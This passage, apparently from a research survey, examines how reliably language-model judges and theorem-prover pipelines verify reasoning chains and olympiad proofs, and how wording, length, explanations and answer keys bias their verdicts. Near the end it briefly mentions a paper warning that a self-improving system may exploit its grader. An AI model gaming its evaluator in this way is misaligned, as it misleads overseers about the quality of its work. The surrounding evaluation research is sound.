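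| Judge | Intact chain | Routine omission | Substantive omission | Wrong sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Blind to omissions | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Demands every step | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Accepts everything | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

Madiraju's results give the verdicts in the first column but only a mixture of those in the next two, so they can't distinguish the first two rows.

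Some of the substantive omissions should come from proofs of true claims. A judge can reject the proof about real numbers by trying x = 1/2, without noticing that the proof skips a case. If the claim is true, it has no counterexample, so the judge can't reject the proof this way. Such items take more work to write, because a competent reader must not be able to fill the gap quickly.

The experimenters would also need a reliable way to tell the two kinds of omission apart. Asking for opinions about importance may not be enough. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade how much each clinical detail mattered, the models barely agreed beyond chance (kappa 0.18), although agreement was higher (0.66) with a written rubric and a different pair of models. The test for critical gaps that Nie and colleagues put in their prompt could serve as such a rubric for mathematics. It would be more direct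 to give people the shortened chains and see who can write the missing step and how long it takes them.

Finally, each judge should answer a second question about the same chains, namely whether every needed inference is written down. If a judge passes substantive omissions under the first question but reports them under the second, it can detect the omissions and needs only a better prompt. If it passes them under both, a stricter instruction won't help, and the developer would have to give it a list of steps to look for.

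## Judges compared with a theorem prover

People can disagree about whether an omission matters, but formal logic offers a cleaner test of whether a conclusion follows from its premises. It follows if it is true in every possible situation where the premises are true. A program called a theorem prover can often check this without human labels by adding the negation of the conclusion to the premises and searching for a contradiction.

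Suppose the premises are "Anna has a key" and "anyone with a key can open the door". Adding "Anna cannot open the door" creates a contradiction, so the premises imply that Anna can open it. Without the second premise, there is no contradiction and the conclusion no longer follows, however natural it sounds.

The prover works on symbols, so someone has to translate the reasoning first. In the experiments below, a language model does this.

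### The missing rule in LogicGraph

*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 900 logic problems built backwards from their conclusions. A program picks one of seven basic argument forms and creates premises that would yield the conclusion, then treats some of those premises as conclusions and repeats the process. Each problem has 2 to 19 different routes to its conclusion. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp turns the symbols into a story, such as one about a team studying drought-resistant wheat, and the theorem prover Prover9 checks every inference in the underlying structure.

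The models being tested write out as many solutions as they can find, citing the rules, facts and earlier steps that each step uses. To check a step, a language model translates the step and only the premises it cites into Prover9's notation. Prover9 then tests whether the step follows from those premises. It also tests whether the final conclusion follows from the original premises used in the solution.

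In one problem, Rule 5 states that if "operational" and "dispensers" are both true, then "controlled" is true. (These are abbreviations of longer statements.) A solution by Qwen3-235B cited the rule and both facts, and every evaluator accepted it. QwQ-32B's solution instead reasoned as follows:

1. "Operational" is true, from an earlier step.
2. "Dispensers" is true, from the list of facts.
3. Therefore, "controlled" is true.

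Nothing cited here connects the first two statements to the third. Adding "not controlled" creates no contradiction, so the verifier rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it. Wu and colleagues think the judges filled the gap by reconstructing the missing rule from the context or from their own expectations.

How bad this is depends on where the judge got the premise. Rule 5 was part of the problem, so if a step may use anything in the problem, this one is valid and only lacks a citation. If the judge accepted "controlled" because it sounded plausible, that would be much worse, since the judge would then accept the step even if the problem contained no such rule. One could test this by deleting Rule 5 from the problem and running the judge again.

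### How often the judges disagreed with the verifier

Four graduate students who co-wrote the paper labelled steps and whole proofs by hand. The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with their labels.

| Evaluator | Steps | Whole proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with thinking, as judge | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | 86.1% | 83.9% |
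| Prover9, with Gemini 2.5 Flash translating | 97.6% | 94.9% |
| Prover9, with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp translating | 98.8% | 95.2% |

Wu and colleagues don't report how often the judges disagreed with the verifier, but we can estimate it. The better verifier differed from the annotators on only 1.2% of steps. If the annotators, verifier and judges all labelled the same steps, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp must have disagreed with that verifier on 22% to 24% of them, its thinking version on 12% to 14%, and Gemini 3 Pro on 13% to 15%.

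DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp disagreed with the annotators on 23% of steps as a judge but on only about 1% when it translated the steps for Prover9. It could evidently parse the steps, so as a judge it may have misjudged what followed from them, or it may have been answering a different question. The paper includes the translator's prompt but not the judges', so it's unclear whether the judges were told that only cited premises counted. Without that instruction, a judge had good reason to accept "controlled".

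The paper doesn't report separate catch and false alarm rates, only examples of errors in both directions. In one example, a step concluded that there was no infection from three premises: either A or B is true, A rules out an infection, and B rules out an infection. Prover9 confirmed that the step is valid, but according to the paper's text, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rejected it when acting as the judge. According to a figure caption, the judge accepted the step, which would not have been an error. LogicGraph therefore shows that gap-filling happens, but not how common it is or whether judges are too lenient overall.

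### Checking steps against all the premises

In December 2025, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, described a similar tool called MATP. It checks a chain in four stages:

1. GPT-4o translates the premises, the proposed conclusion and the steps into first-order logic, which has symbols for objects, their properties, "all" and "some". "Every lorpus is a numpus" becomes ∀x (Lorpus(x) → Numpus(x)).
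2. A script converts the formulas into a format that the theorem prover Vampire can read.
3. Vampire labels each step "true" if the premises prove it, "false" if they prove its opposite, and "unknown" if they do neither.
4. MATP collects the true steps and tests whether they are enough to establish the right answer, which is a check for completeness.

GPT-4o gets up to three attempts at the translation. It tries again if the formulas don't run or if Vampire's result for the conclusion contradicts the data set's answer. This gives MATP an advantage over an ordinary judge, because it can discard bad translations using the known answer, which isn't available for a new problem.

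Ten models wrote chains for 1,083 problems from three collections. ProntoQA-OOD uses invented words like "lorpus", ProofWriter uses simple facts and rules about people and animals, and FOLIO has human-written problems about the real world. Three of the authors labelled the steps in a sample of 600 chains, all of which had translations that Vampire could run. The table compares MATP with two judges prompted to give the same three labels.

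| Collection | MATP | GPT-4o as judge | DeepSeek-R1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA-OOD | 94.3 | 47.8 | 61.3 |
| ProofWriter | 91.2 | 49.4 | 42.4 |
| FOLIO | 84.4 | 45.2 | 37.6 |

These figures are macro F1 scores, averages of the F1 scores for "true", "false" and "unknown". They probably make the judges look far worse than they were, because each label counts equally, however rare it is. Suppose a sample has 140 steps, all true, and a judge calls one of them unknown. Its F1 is 99.64% for "true" and zero for "unknown", so one mistake reduces its average over the labels that occur to 49.82%. GPT-4o scored 49.82 on DeepSeek-R1's ProntoQA-OOD chains. The match may be a coincidence, but nearly all of those chains were fully valid, so a few mistakes could easily have produced such a score. MATP's own scores also varied widely, probably for the same reason. On ProofWriter it scored 100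 for five of the ten models' chains but 52 for DeepSeek-R1's.

Both judges often labelled correct steps as false or unknown when the inference was implicit or combined several premises. This seems to be the opposite of gap-filling, but the two verifiers also apply different standards. LogicGraph checks a step against only the premises that the step cites, while MATP checks it against every premise in the problem. MATP would accept "controlled", because Rule 5 is in the problem, so accepting that step would be an error in LogicGraph and rejecting it would be an error in MATP. Anyone who compares a judge with a prover should first decide which premises a step may use, and tell the judge.

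#### Chains with key steps removed

Zheng, Li and colleagues also tested whether judges could recognise an incomplete chain. They took 200 ProntoQA-OOD chains and, in half of them, removed key steps and inserted irrelevant text. Some chains in each half contained a false step.

| Evaluator | Incomplete chains caught | Complete chains called incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87% | 6% |

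MATP classified 198 of the 200 chains correctly. The judges did much better here than in the deleted-step tests in mathematics. The irrelevant text may have given them a clue, and the prompt explicitly asked whether the steps supported the answer. A judge also can't rely on general knowledge for a claim such as "every lorpus is a numpus", because the terms are invented.

A judge could still fill the gap from the listed premises, and DeepSeek-R1 seems to have done so. Zheng, Li and colleagues found that it often checked whether the premises, rather than the written steps, supported the conclusion. It passed 13 of the 100 incomplete chains, a rough upper estimate of how often it filled gaps in this test.

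### Errors in translation

A prover's verdict is reliable only if the reasoning has been translated accurately into formal logic. MATP failed to evaluate about 1% of the chains in each of the two simpler collections but 32% in FOLIO, where the language is more natural. One FOLIO translation turned "either a plant or an animal" into a formula that allowed something to be both. Some of the failures were due to wrong answers in FOLIO itself.

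Other errors get past the check against the known answer. In one FOLIO chain, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that a pet dog is a type of pet. GPT-4o translated this as "all dogs are pets", which the premises don't support, so MATP marked a correct step as unknown.

A translator, like a judge, can make bad reasoning look good by filling in its gaps. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, describe a system that checks students' proofs by translating them into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. They warn that the translator might silently repair a flawed argument, and the student would then never learn about the flaw.

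*Magenta* (2026) uses a language-model judge to check whether a Lean statement matches the original problem. This can prevent some false certificates, but the result then depends partly on how the judge interprets them. A failed proof does not necessarily mean the answer is false, because translation and proof search can both fail for unrelated reasons (*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, 2026).

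### Steps that a prover rejects and a reader accepts

Even with a perfect translation into logic, entailment is a stricter standard than ordinary reading. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chain that says Charlie, born in 2005, is at most 18 in 2023. Readers accept this, but a prover can't derive it without a premise such as "a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year".

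VeriCoT uses a language model to supply such premises from the source text or common sense, and then checks the step again. Feng and colleagues tested it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ProofWriter, biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax law questions (SARA). They also tested a version that could not add premises.

| Collection | Right answers | Chains passed without added premises | Chains passed with added premises | Right answers among chains passed with added premises |
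|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 75.8% | 3.3% | 45.2% | 94.1% |
| BioASQ | 81.4% | 2.9% | 25.3% | 84.3% |
| SARA | 80.0% | 0.6% | 15.2% | 87.0% |

Without added premises, the check rejected more than 99% of the tax-law chains, although 80% of the answers were right. Some of those chains must have been flawed, and others were hard to translate, but the check is of little use for grading if it rejects almost every chain. Adding premises helped a lot, but most chains still failed. On BioASQ, passing the check was also only weak evidence that the answer was right.

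VeriCoT also fills gaps, but it lists each premise it adds so that a person can reject a bad one. This matters because readers can be too charitable. In an example from *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a model judged two pieces of code equivalent because one called a function named "has_value" and the other checked that "IsEmpty" was false. The names suggest that the functions are opposites, but they may not be. In a test on 20 pairs of programs, the paper's formal check caught six of the model's eight wrong verdicts.

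Rejection by a solver is weak evidence of bad reasoning. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a solver to check steps after writing out their implicit assumptions. Before the system made any corrections, Gemini 2.5 answered 99% of one set of ProntoQA problems correctly, but an average of 64% of its steps went unverified. The problems are simple, so it's unlikely that most of its steps were invalid. A step can also go unverified because its translation into logic is malformed or because the solver can't determine whether it follows.

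### A comparison on mathematical proofs

LogicGraph and MATP mostly use tidy problems with explicit rules, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real reasoning is more ambiguous. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge with a formal check on ordinary mathematical proofs. GPT-5.4 had to identify the first faulty step or mark the proof as correct, either by reading the proof directly or with help from Lean. Experts had verified the reference labels.

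| Proofs | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 350 olympiad problems | 72.3% | 81.4% |
| 200 university problems | 75.0% | 84.5% |

The formal check helped, but much less than in LogicGraph. It reduced wrong verdicts from 97 to 65 on the olympiad problems and from 50 to 31 on the university ones, a little over a third overall. In LogicGraph, using DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as a translator instead of a judge removed about 95% of its disagreements with the annotators. The tasks and measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that results on logic puzzles exaggerate how much a prover can help elsewhere.

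FaithSieve breaks the proof into small inferences and sends only the suspicious ones to Lean for checking. Checking only the final result could miss errors in the reasoning. In the lamp problem, a prover could show that the customer pays 85 euros even if the chain relied on the false discount rule, because the prover would construct its own proof. FaithSieve also scores how faithfully each Lean statement preserves the original claim, and uses Lean's result only if the score is high enough.

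Some of the improvement may come from splitting the proof into parts rather than from using Lean, and the overall scores don't measure the two effects separately. Barkallah and colleagues' method keeps the parts in ordinary language, so it avoids translation into symbols, but a language model still has to judge each part.

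## How wording, length and the final answer sway the verdict

A language model judge reads a chain of thought as prose, so its verdict may depend on the style. A theorem prover avoids this problem because translating the chain into symbols removes its style. To test a judge for this effect, an experimenter changes the presentation, keeps the inferences and the judge's instructions the same, and checks whether the verdict changes.

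Step 2 of the sound chain about the lamps reads, "20% of 100 is 20, so the discounted price is 100 − 20 = 80 euros." A longer version might read, "Let me think carefully about the discount. The lamps come to 100 euros, and 20% of 100 is clearly 20. Taking 20 from 100 leaves a discounted price of 80 euros." Both make the same inference, so a judge should accept both. It should also reject the false rule that a 20% discount takes 20 euros off any price, whether the step stating it is short or padded.

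A test of padding needs faulty steps as well as sound ones. If padding makes a judge accept more steps of both kinds, a test with only sound steps would make it appear to improve accuracy. The unaltered prompt must also be sent twice, because a judge may change its verdict by chance. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract these chance changes. If 12% of verdicts change after padding and 7% change on a plain repeat, the padding accounts for about 5 percentage points.

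### A right answer after a wrong step

*Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) used simple equations to test whether a correct final answer makes a judge lenient. It kept the faulty step and changed the final answer. For example, a solution to 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 might reach 2x = −10 instead of 2x = −12. One version then ended with x = −5, which is wrong but follows from the mistake. Another ended with the right answer, x = −6. Three small open models judged 360 solutions of each kind.

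| Judge | Faulty solutions caught (wrong / right answer) | First error located (wrong / right answer) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 98.1% / 98.3% | 97.8% / 98.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.5% / 83.1% | 82.2% / 81.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 97.8% / 98.3% | 97.2% / 98.3% |

Restoring the right answer hardly changed the catch rates or the location rates. The catch rates alone would be weak evidence that the answer didn't sway the judges, because restoring it creates a second fault (x = −6 doesn't follow from 2x = −10), and noticing that fault could cancel out any leniency. The location rates are better evidence, because the second fault can't help a judge locate the first. So a right answer probably didn't sway these judges on short, standard solutions. It could still matter on harder problems, where a judge can't easily check the steps and has more reason to rely on the answer.

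The low catch rates in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* don't establish whether the final answer sways stronger judges, because that test had no matching solutions with wrong answers for comparison.

Mazdarani and Toxtli found a much larger effect when the solutions took an unusual route, such as doubling both sides of the equation first. The judges rejected 76% to 85% of the valid solutions of this kind. gpt-oss-20B rejected 76% of the valid ones and 72% of the faulty ones, so its verdicts were no better than chance. An unusual route changes the steps themselves, so this isn't purely a reaction to presentation. A third of the routes also involved squaring or multiplying by an expression containing x, which can introduce false roots. The solutions checked for these, but a strict judge might have objected anyway. Even if gpt-oss-20B rejected all of those solutions, it must also have rejected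 at least 63% of the other valid ones, which used only elementary moves.

### Explanations that make wrong answers look right

Reasoning can also sway a judge's verdict on the answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked ten judges whether answers to factual questions were right, with the answering model's reasoning either hidden or shown. Qwen3-8B wrote the 500 answers, of which 116 were right. In this table, the catch rate applies to wrong answers and the false alarm rate to right ones.

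| Judge (reasoning hidden → shown) | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 14% | 16% → 4% | 67% → 55% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 42% → 26% | 6% → 6% | 68% → 60% |
| GPT-4o | 70% → 71% | 11% → 17% | 79% → 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% → 77% | 9% → 25% | 73% → 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% → 92% | 9% → 44% | 81% → 74% |

Seeing the reasoning made the weaker judges accept nearly everything. Tu and colleagues conclude that the stronger judges could use it as evidence, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's plain accuracy rose from 76% to 84%. But more than three-quarters of the answers were wrong, so a judge could gain accuracy by rejecting more answers. Claude rejected 51 of the 116 right answers after seeing the reasoning, up from 11. Of the five judges in the table, only DeepSeek-V3.1 improved in balanced accuracy. The judges also had to answer without reasoning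 first, which may have made them easier to sway.

Even the strong judges became more lenient when DeepSeek-V3.1 had written the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suspect that its chains look plausible and well organised even when they lead to a wrong answer.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shift in 14 judges that checked answers to questions about images. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 28.6% when a chain of thought came with the answer. They also rejected fewer right answers, 11.7% instead of 23.3%. These changes largely offset each other, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points even though the judges accepted more wrong answers. The judges were more willing to accept answers in general, with no clear change in how well they could tell right from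 wrong.

Two controls help explain the shift. Generic text with the form of an explanation but no relevant content made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from a different question made them much stricter. So extra text makes a judge more likely to accept an answer only when it supports that particular answer. Deliberately persuasive arguments worked no better on average than plain explanations. Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead caught slightly more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Rewritten reasoning can also mislead judges that decide whether a web agent has completed its task.

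#### Do explanations help at all?

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured whether explanations help a rater tell right answers from wrong ones. The rater judged each answer once without the explanation and once with it. They sorted the answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the rater had judged it correctly without the explanation. For each group, they calculated the share of verdicts that were correct after the rater saw the explanation, then averaged the four shares to get a score. A rater who accepts every answer is correct in two groups and wrong in the other two, so they score 0.5, the same as a rater who guesses.

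With three inexpensive 2025 models as raters, explanations by three small open models scored 0.73 to 0.78 on mathematics and 0.62 to 0.69 on factual questions. The explanations therefore helped somewhat, but were far from enough for the raters to identify every wrong answer.

Nineteen students also rated answers to competition problems. Their ratings were correct 83.6% of the time without the explanations and 80.9% with them, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that explanations can hurt accuracy. But each student rated only eight answers with explanations and eight without, so the difference is between 123 and 127 correct ratings out of 152, which could easily be chance.

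Seeing the explanations raised the model raters' accuracy on the same problems from 55% to 85%. The gain was this large partly because Zhu and colleagues had chosen the 40 problems so that quick verdicts without explanations were wrong about half the time. When the models could reason briefly before each verdict, explanations raised their accuracy only from 85% to 91%.

### Length, numbering and paraphrase

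Process reward models seem to favour longer steps. *CoLD* (2025) used DeepSeek-V3 to lengthen steps without changing their meaning, and process reward models consistently gave the longer versions higher scores. The extra length changes a verdict only if it moves the score past the cut-off. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that these models often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. It attributes this partly to their training data, which contains more correct steps than incorrect ones.

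Length also sways prompted judges, though reasoning before giving a verdict seems to reduce the effect. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared a judge with and without a thinking mode under several irrelevant cues. Of these cues, padding did the most harm to the non-thinking version, whose consistency averaged 73.9 out of 100. The thinking version was more consistent under every cue.

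To test the effect of paraphrasing, Zhu and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model rewrite explanations in numbered steps, in a more formal style, or in a simpler and less repetitive style, while keeping the final answer. On grade-school problems, every style made it harder for raters to tell right answers from wrong ones. Numbering lowered the score by 0.02 to 0.05, depending on which model had written the explanation, and simplifying lowered it by 0.06 to 0.08. On competition problems, the effects were small, with some increases and some decreases.

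This is only weak evidence about numbering, because the numbered rewrites also spelled out steps that the original had left implicit. The small model that rewrote them may also have introduced or removed errors. The score can also miss the kind of shift that Cai and colleagues found, because if a style makes raters accept more right answers and more wrong ones, the gains and losses can cancel. A cleaner test would use a script to number the steps in the existing text without changing the wording, and would report the catch and false alarm rates separately.

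Tu and colleagues came closer to changing fluency alone. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements into each chain, such as the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. When the statements came at the start of the chain, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. Since 44.8% of the answers in this sample were right, GPT-4o must have rejected at least 59% of the right ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 1% of all answers.

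The same statements did less harm at the end of the chain, where GPT-4o still accepted 39.2% of answers. Making all four statements false didn't consistently lower acceptance, and GPT-4o accepted slightly more answers with four false statements at the start than with four true ones. The judges seem to have reacted more to the interruption than to the falsehoods. A sudden remark about the Earth's orbit can reasonably suggest a problem with the response, but it doesn't justify rejecting a correct answer.

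### Confident, emotional and reflective phrases

Models trained to reason often write phrases such as "wait, let me think", and these phrases can also sway them as judges. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Wang, Lou and colleagues placed such a phrase between two competing answers. Three judges, DeepSeek-R1, a Llama model distilled from it and DeepSeek-V3, became more likely to prefer the later answer. The researchers suggest that the judges treat the earlier text as preliminary reasoning and the later text as the conclusion. The answers came from datasets of human preferences, so the experiment doesn't show that such a phrase would make a judge accept an invalid step.

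Claims about other people's opinions can sway a model even when a question has a definite right answer. In the same experiments, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics questions fell from 92% to 82% when the prompt falsely said that most people favoured a wrong option. A false appeal to an authority lowered its accuracy only from 94% to 91%, but lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 60% to 33%.

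Lukassen and colleagues found that emotional tone had a very large effect on typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Rewriting the better of two answers in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. However, the worse answer was meant to be equally correct but less clear, so the models were misjudging quality rather than making mistakes about logic. General models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, were less biased overall.

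In an experiment by Park and colleagues, people reported fewer errors when the wording was confident. Zhu and colleagues tested whether hedging could, conversely, warn a judge about doubtful reasoning. They rewrote the explanations in which a model had the least confidence so that they sounded unsure. The score usually rose by less than 0.02, and hedging every explanation worked about as well as hedging only the doubtful ones. The models often didn't recognize their own errors, so their confidence was a poor basis for choosing which explanations to hedge.

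### Whether the judge favours its relatives

Pandit and colleagues saw some sign that Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured its own proofs, but Tu and colleagues found little sign of this among three sizes of Qwen3. With the reasoning visible, Qwen3-8B accepted 61.7% of its own answers, while Qwen3-14B accepted 62.6% of the same answers and Qwen3-32B accepted 65.1%. When Qwen3-8B judged each answer immediately after writing it, which made clear that the work was its own, it accepted 61.4%.

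All three judges belong to one family, so we can't tell from these figures whether judges favour answers from their own family. On a separate set of Qwen3-8B's answers, the three Qwen judges accepted 84% to 88%, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 93%, and GLM-4-32B accepted 87%. That doesn't look like favouritism, but the judges differ in strictness as well as family. To separate the two effects, judges from each family would have to grade answers from both their own family and the others.

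A label saying who wrote a response can sway a judge even if the text stays the same. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges preferred responses labelled as human to those labelled as a language model's, and preferred both to responses of unknown origin. The judges never mentioned the label in their written justifications, so a judge's explanation isn't a reliable guide to what swayed it. The experiment used general responses, not chains of reasoning.

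### When style is good evidence

Style is some evidence of correctness, because careful reasoners often write more clearly than muddled ones. A judge that can't fully check an argument may therefore do better by considering style than by ignoring it.

Older experiments suggest that wording can sway judges. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had open models compare two models' solutions to mathematics problems. When only the weaker model's solution was correct, the judges' accuracy was often below 20%. Simple programs could also predict 70% to 75% of the judges' verdicts from word choice or patterns of grammar, without checking the mathematics.

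Stephan and colleagues go too far in taking this as evidence that the judges largely ignored the reasoning. If a judge said "both are right" about 60% of pairs, a program could predict 60% of its verdicts by always guessing "both are right". A judge may also prefer the stronger model's wrong solution because the judge would make the same mistake.

Suppose, though, that a judge relies entirely on polish, accepting every polished chain and rejecting every clumsy one. A strong model writes 500 polished chains, of which 450 are sound, and a weak model writes 500 clumsy ones, of which 150 are sound.

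| Chains judged | Accuracy | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models' chains | 80% | 87.5% | 25% |
| The strong model's chains only | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Both models' chains, all rewritten to sound polished | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The judge's 90% accuracy on the mixed chains is misleading for a developer who wants to find the strong model's 50 faulty chains. The judge doesn't help find any of them, because they are all polished.

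So style can help a judge rank models even when it is nearly useless for checking one model's work. Stephan and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their larger judges consistently identified the stronger of two models, but letting a judge choose between the two models' solutions improved on the stronger model's accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

Training may also weaken the link between style and correctness. Zhu and colleagues looked at wrong answers from the open model Tulu3.1-8B at different stages of its training, all of which raters had accepted before seeing an explanation. After the model had learned from worked examples, raters rejected 72% of these answers once they saw its explanations. After further training on which responses people prefer, they rejected 60%. Zhu and colleagues suspect the later training made wrong explanations more fluent. But the model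 also became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes may have been on harder problems, where any rater would struggle.

### Comparing a chain with a spoiled version

Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *FACT-E*, try to cancel out a judge's liking for coherent text by giving it two coherent texts to compare. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the chain at some point and keep the first part.
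2. Have a model write a new continuation with a deliberate fault, such as a skipped step or a wrong operation.
3. Ask the judge whether the original continuation or the spoiled one follows better from the first part.
4. Repeat with other split points and other faults. The faithfulness score, F, is the share of comparisons that the original wins.

Both continuations are fluent and have the same opening. A judge that responds only to fluency would have no basis for preferring either, so F would be around 0.5, even if that judge would rate the original highly on its own. If the later steps follow from the earlier ones and the judge can detect this, it should nearly always choose the original. This tests whether later steps depend logically on earlier ones, not whether a step influenced the model's own answer.

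Sun, Zuo and colleagues also ask the judge several times whether the chain leads to the right answer. They average its probability of saying yes, counting each "no" as zero, to get a second score, C. The final score is R = F × C. If the original lamp chain wins three of four comparisons (F = 0.75) and C is 0.9, then R is 0.675.

F's weakness is that it depends on which spoiled version the original is compared with. Suppose the original uses the false discount rule, while the spoiled version says that 20% of 100 is 25. A judge could sensibly prefer the original because it reaches the right price, and F would then be high despite the invalid step. C wouldn't lower the score either, because the chain still ends at the correct 85 euros. A low F is also ambiguous, because the judge may not be able to tell a sound continuation from a spoiled one.

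Sun, Zuo and colleagues tested the method mainly by generating several chains for each question and keeping the one with the highest score. On competition mathematics, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 78.7% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting to 86.6%. A method that combines several sampled answers reached 82.8%. Qwen3-14B gained nothing from the full method, scoring 92.9% instead of 93.2%, but reached 94.3% with a version that checked fewer split points.

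These results show that the score can help pick right answers, but a chain with a right answer counts as a success even if its steps are bad. C could also account for much of the gain. Running F alone on ProcessBench would better test whether it detects invalid reasoning. F may also respond to things other than invalid reasoning. One chain about a power of 1 scored only 0.596 after it mentioned an irrelevant rule about raising numbers to the power of 0, though its conclusion didn't depend on that rule.

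## Grading whole proofs and the effects of prompt and repetition

Developers often need one verdict on a whole proof rather than a verdict on each step. Mathematics competitions already have standards for grading whole proofs, such as the mark from 0 to 7 that graders at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) give each solution. Researchers have built three collections of model-written proofs with human marks or verdicts.

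IMO-GradingBench, the largest of these benchmarks, contains 1,000 proofs that Google DeepMind's internal models wrote for 30 olympiad-style problems (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*). Human experts marked each proof from 0 to 7.

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had five experts mark the 435 proofs in ProofBench, which were written by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The experts marked on the same scale, using marking schemes that Gemini 2.5 Pro had drafted from reference solutions. More than one expert marked 41% of the proofs, and their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

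ProofArena has 204 proofs from three 2025 competitions, each labelled right or wrong. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, consider its labels the most reliable they used, because most of the proofs had at least two human graders or official acceptance. But Gemini wrote most of the correct proofs, so a judge could do well by recognising Gemini's style. Mahdavi and colleagues showed the danger of such shortcuts on another collection, using a rule that rejected every proof about a triangle and accepted the others only if they contained a row of three dashes. The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1.

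### Turning marks into verdicts

To test whether a judge can tell correct proofs from incorrect ones, researchers must choose the lowest mark that counts as correct. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, accept only a 7. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, also accepts a 6, the mark for a nearly correct proof with minor errors. If a judge rejects a proof marked 6 because of a minor error, Naik and colleagues count the rejection as correct, while Grayzel counts it as a false alarm.

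The marks a judge is allowed to give also matter. Grayzel's judges could answer only 0, 1, 6 or 7. All three judges passed 45 proofs that the human grader had failed, but the human mark was 4 or 5 for 32 of them. A judge that would have given a proof a 5 had to choose between 1 and 6, and a 6 is a pass. So some of these apparent misses may be due to the answer scale rather than a failure to detect the flaw.

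### Agreement on averages and on single proofs

Luong and colleagues built an automatic grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem. They compared its average mark for each of 14 models with the average human mark. The correlation was 0.96 on a basic set of problems and 0.93 on an advanced set. Across 170 of DeepMind's internal systems, it was 0.87.

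Agreement on single proofs was far lower. In a separate test on IMO-GradingBench, judges sorted each proof into one of four classes, from correct to incorrect. The best judge, o3, chose the right class for 54.0% of proofs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 44.3%. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time. These judges had no reference solution or guidelines, which explains part of the difference.

Averaging explains much of the rest. If a grader is typically off by two points on a single proof and its errors are independent, its average over 30 proofs would be off by only about 0.4 points (2 ÷ √30). The models' average human marks on the advanced problems ranged from about 0.2 to 4.6 points, so errors of 0.4 would hardly change the correlation. A constant error doesn't affect the correlation at all, so a grader that gave every model two points too many could still correlate perfectly with the human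 marks.

A high correlation is therefore good evidence that a grader can rank models, but weak evidence that its verdict on any one proof is right. Even the ranking may be wrong for a system that uses a model judge to improve its own proofs. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which describes such a system, recommends treating a gap between automatic and human marks as a possible sign that the system has exploited its grader.

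#### What a marking scheme adds

Ma and colleagues measured how much a reference solution and a marking scheme help a judge. o3 came within one point of the human mark on 76.5% of proofs with both and 49.5% with neither. Without them, its marks were 0.9 points too high on average, and GPT-4o's were 2.6 points too high. o3 inflated its marks most for bad proofs, probably because a judge without a reference can't assess how close an attempt is to a solution.

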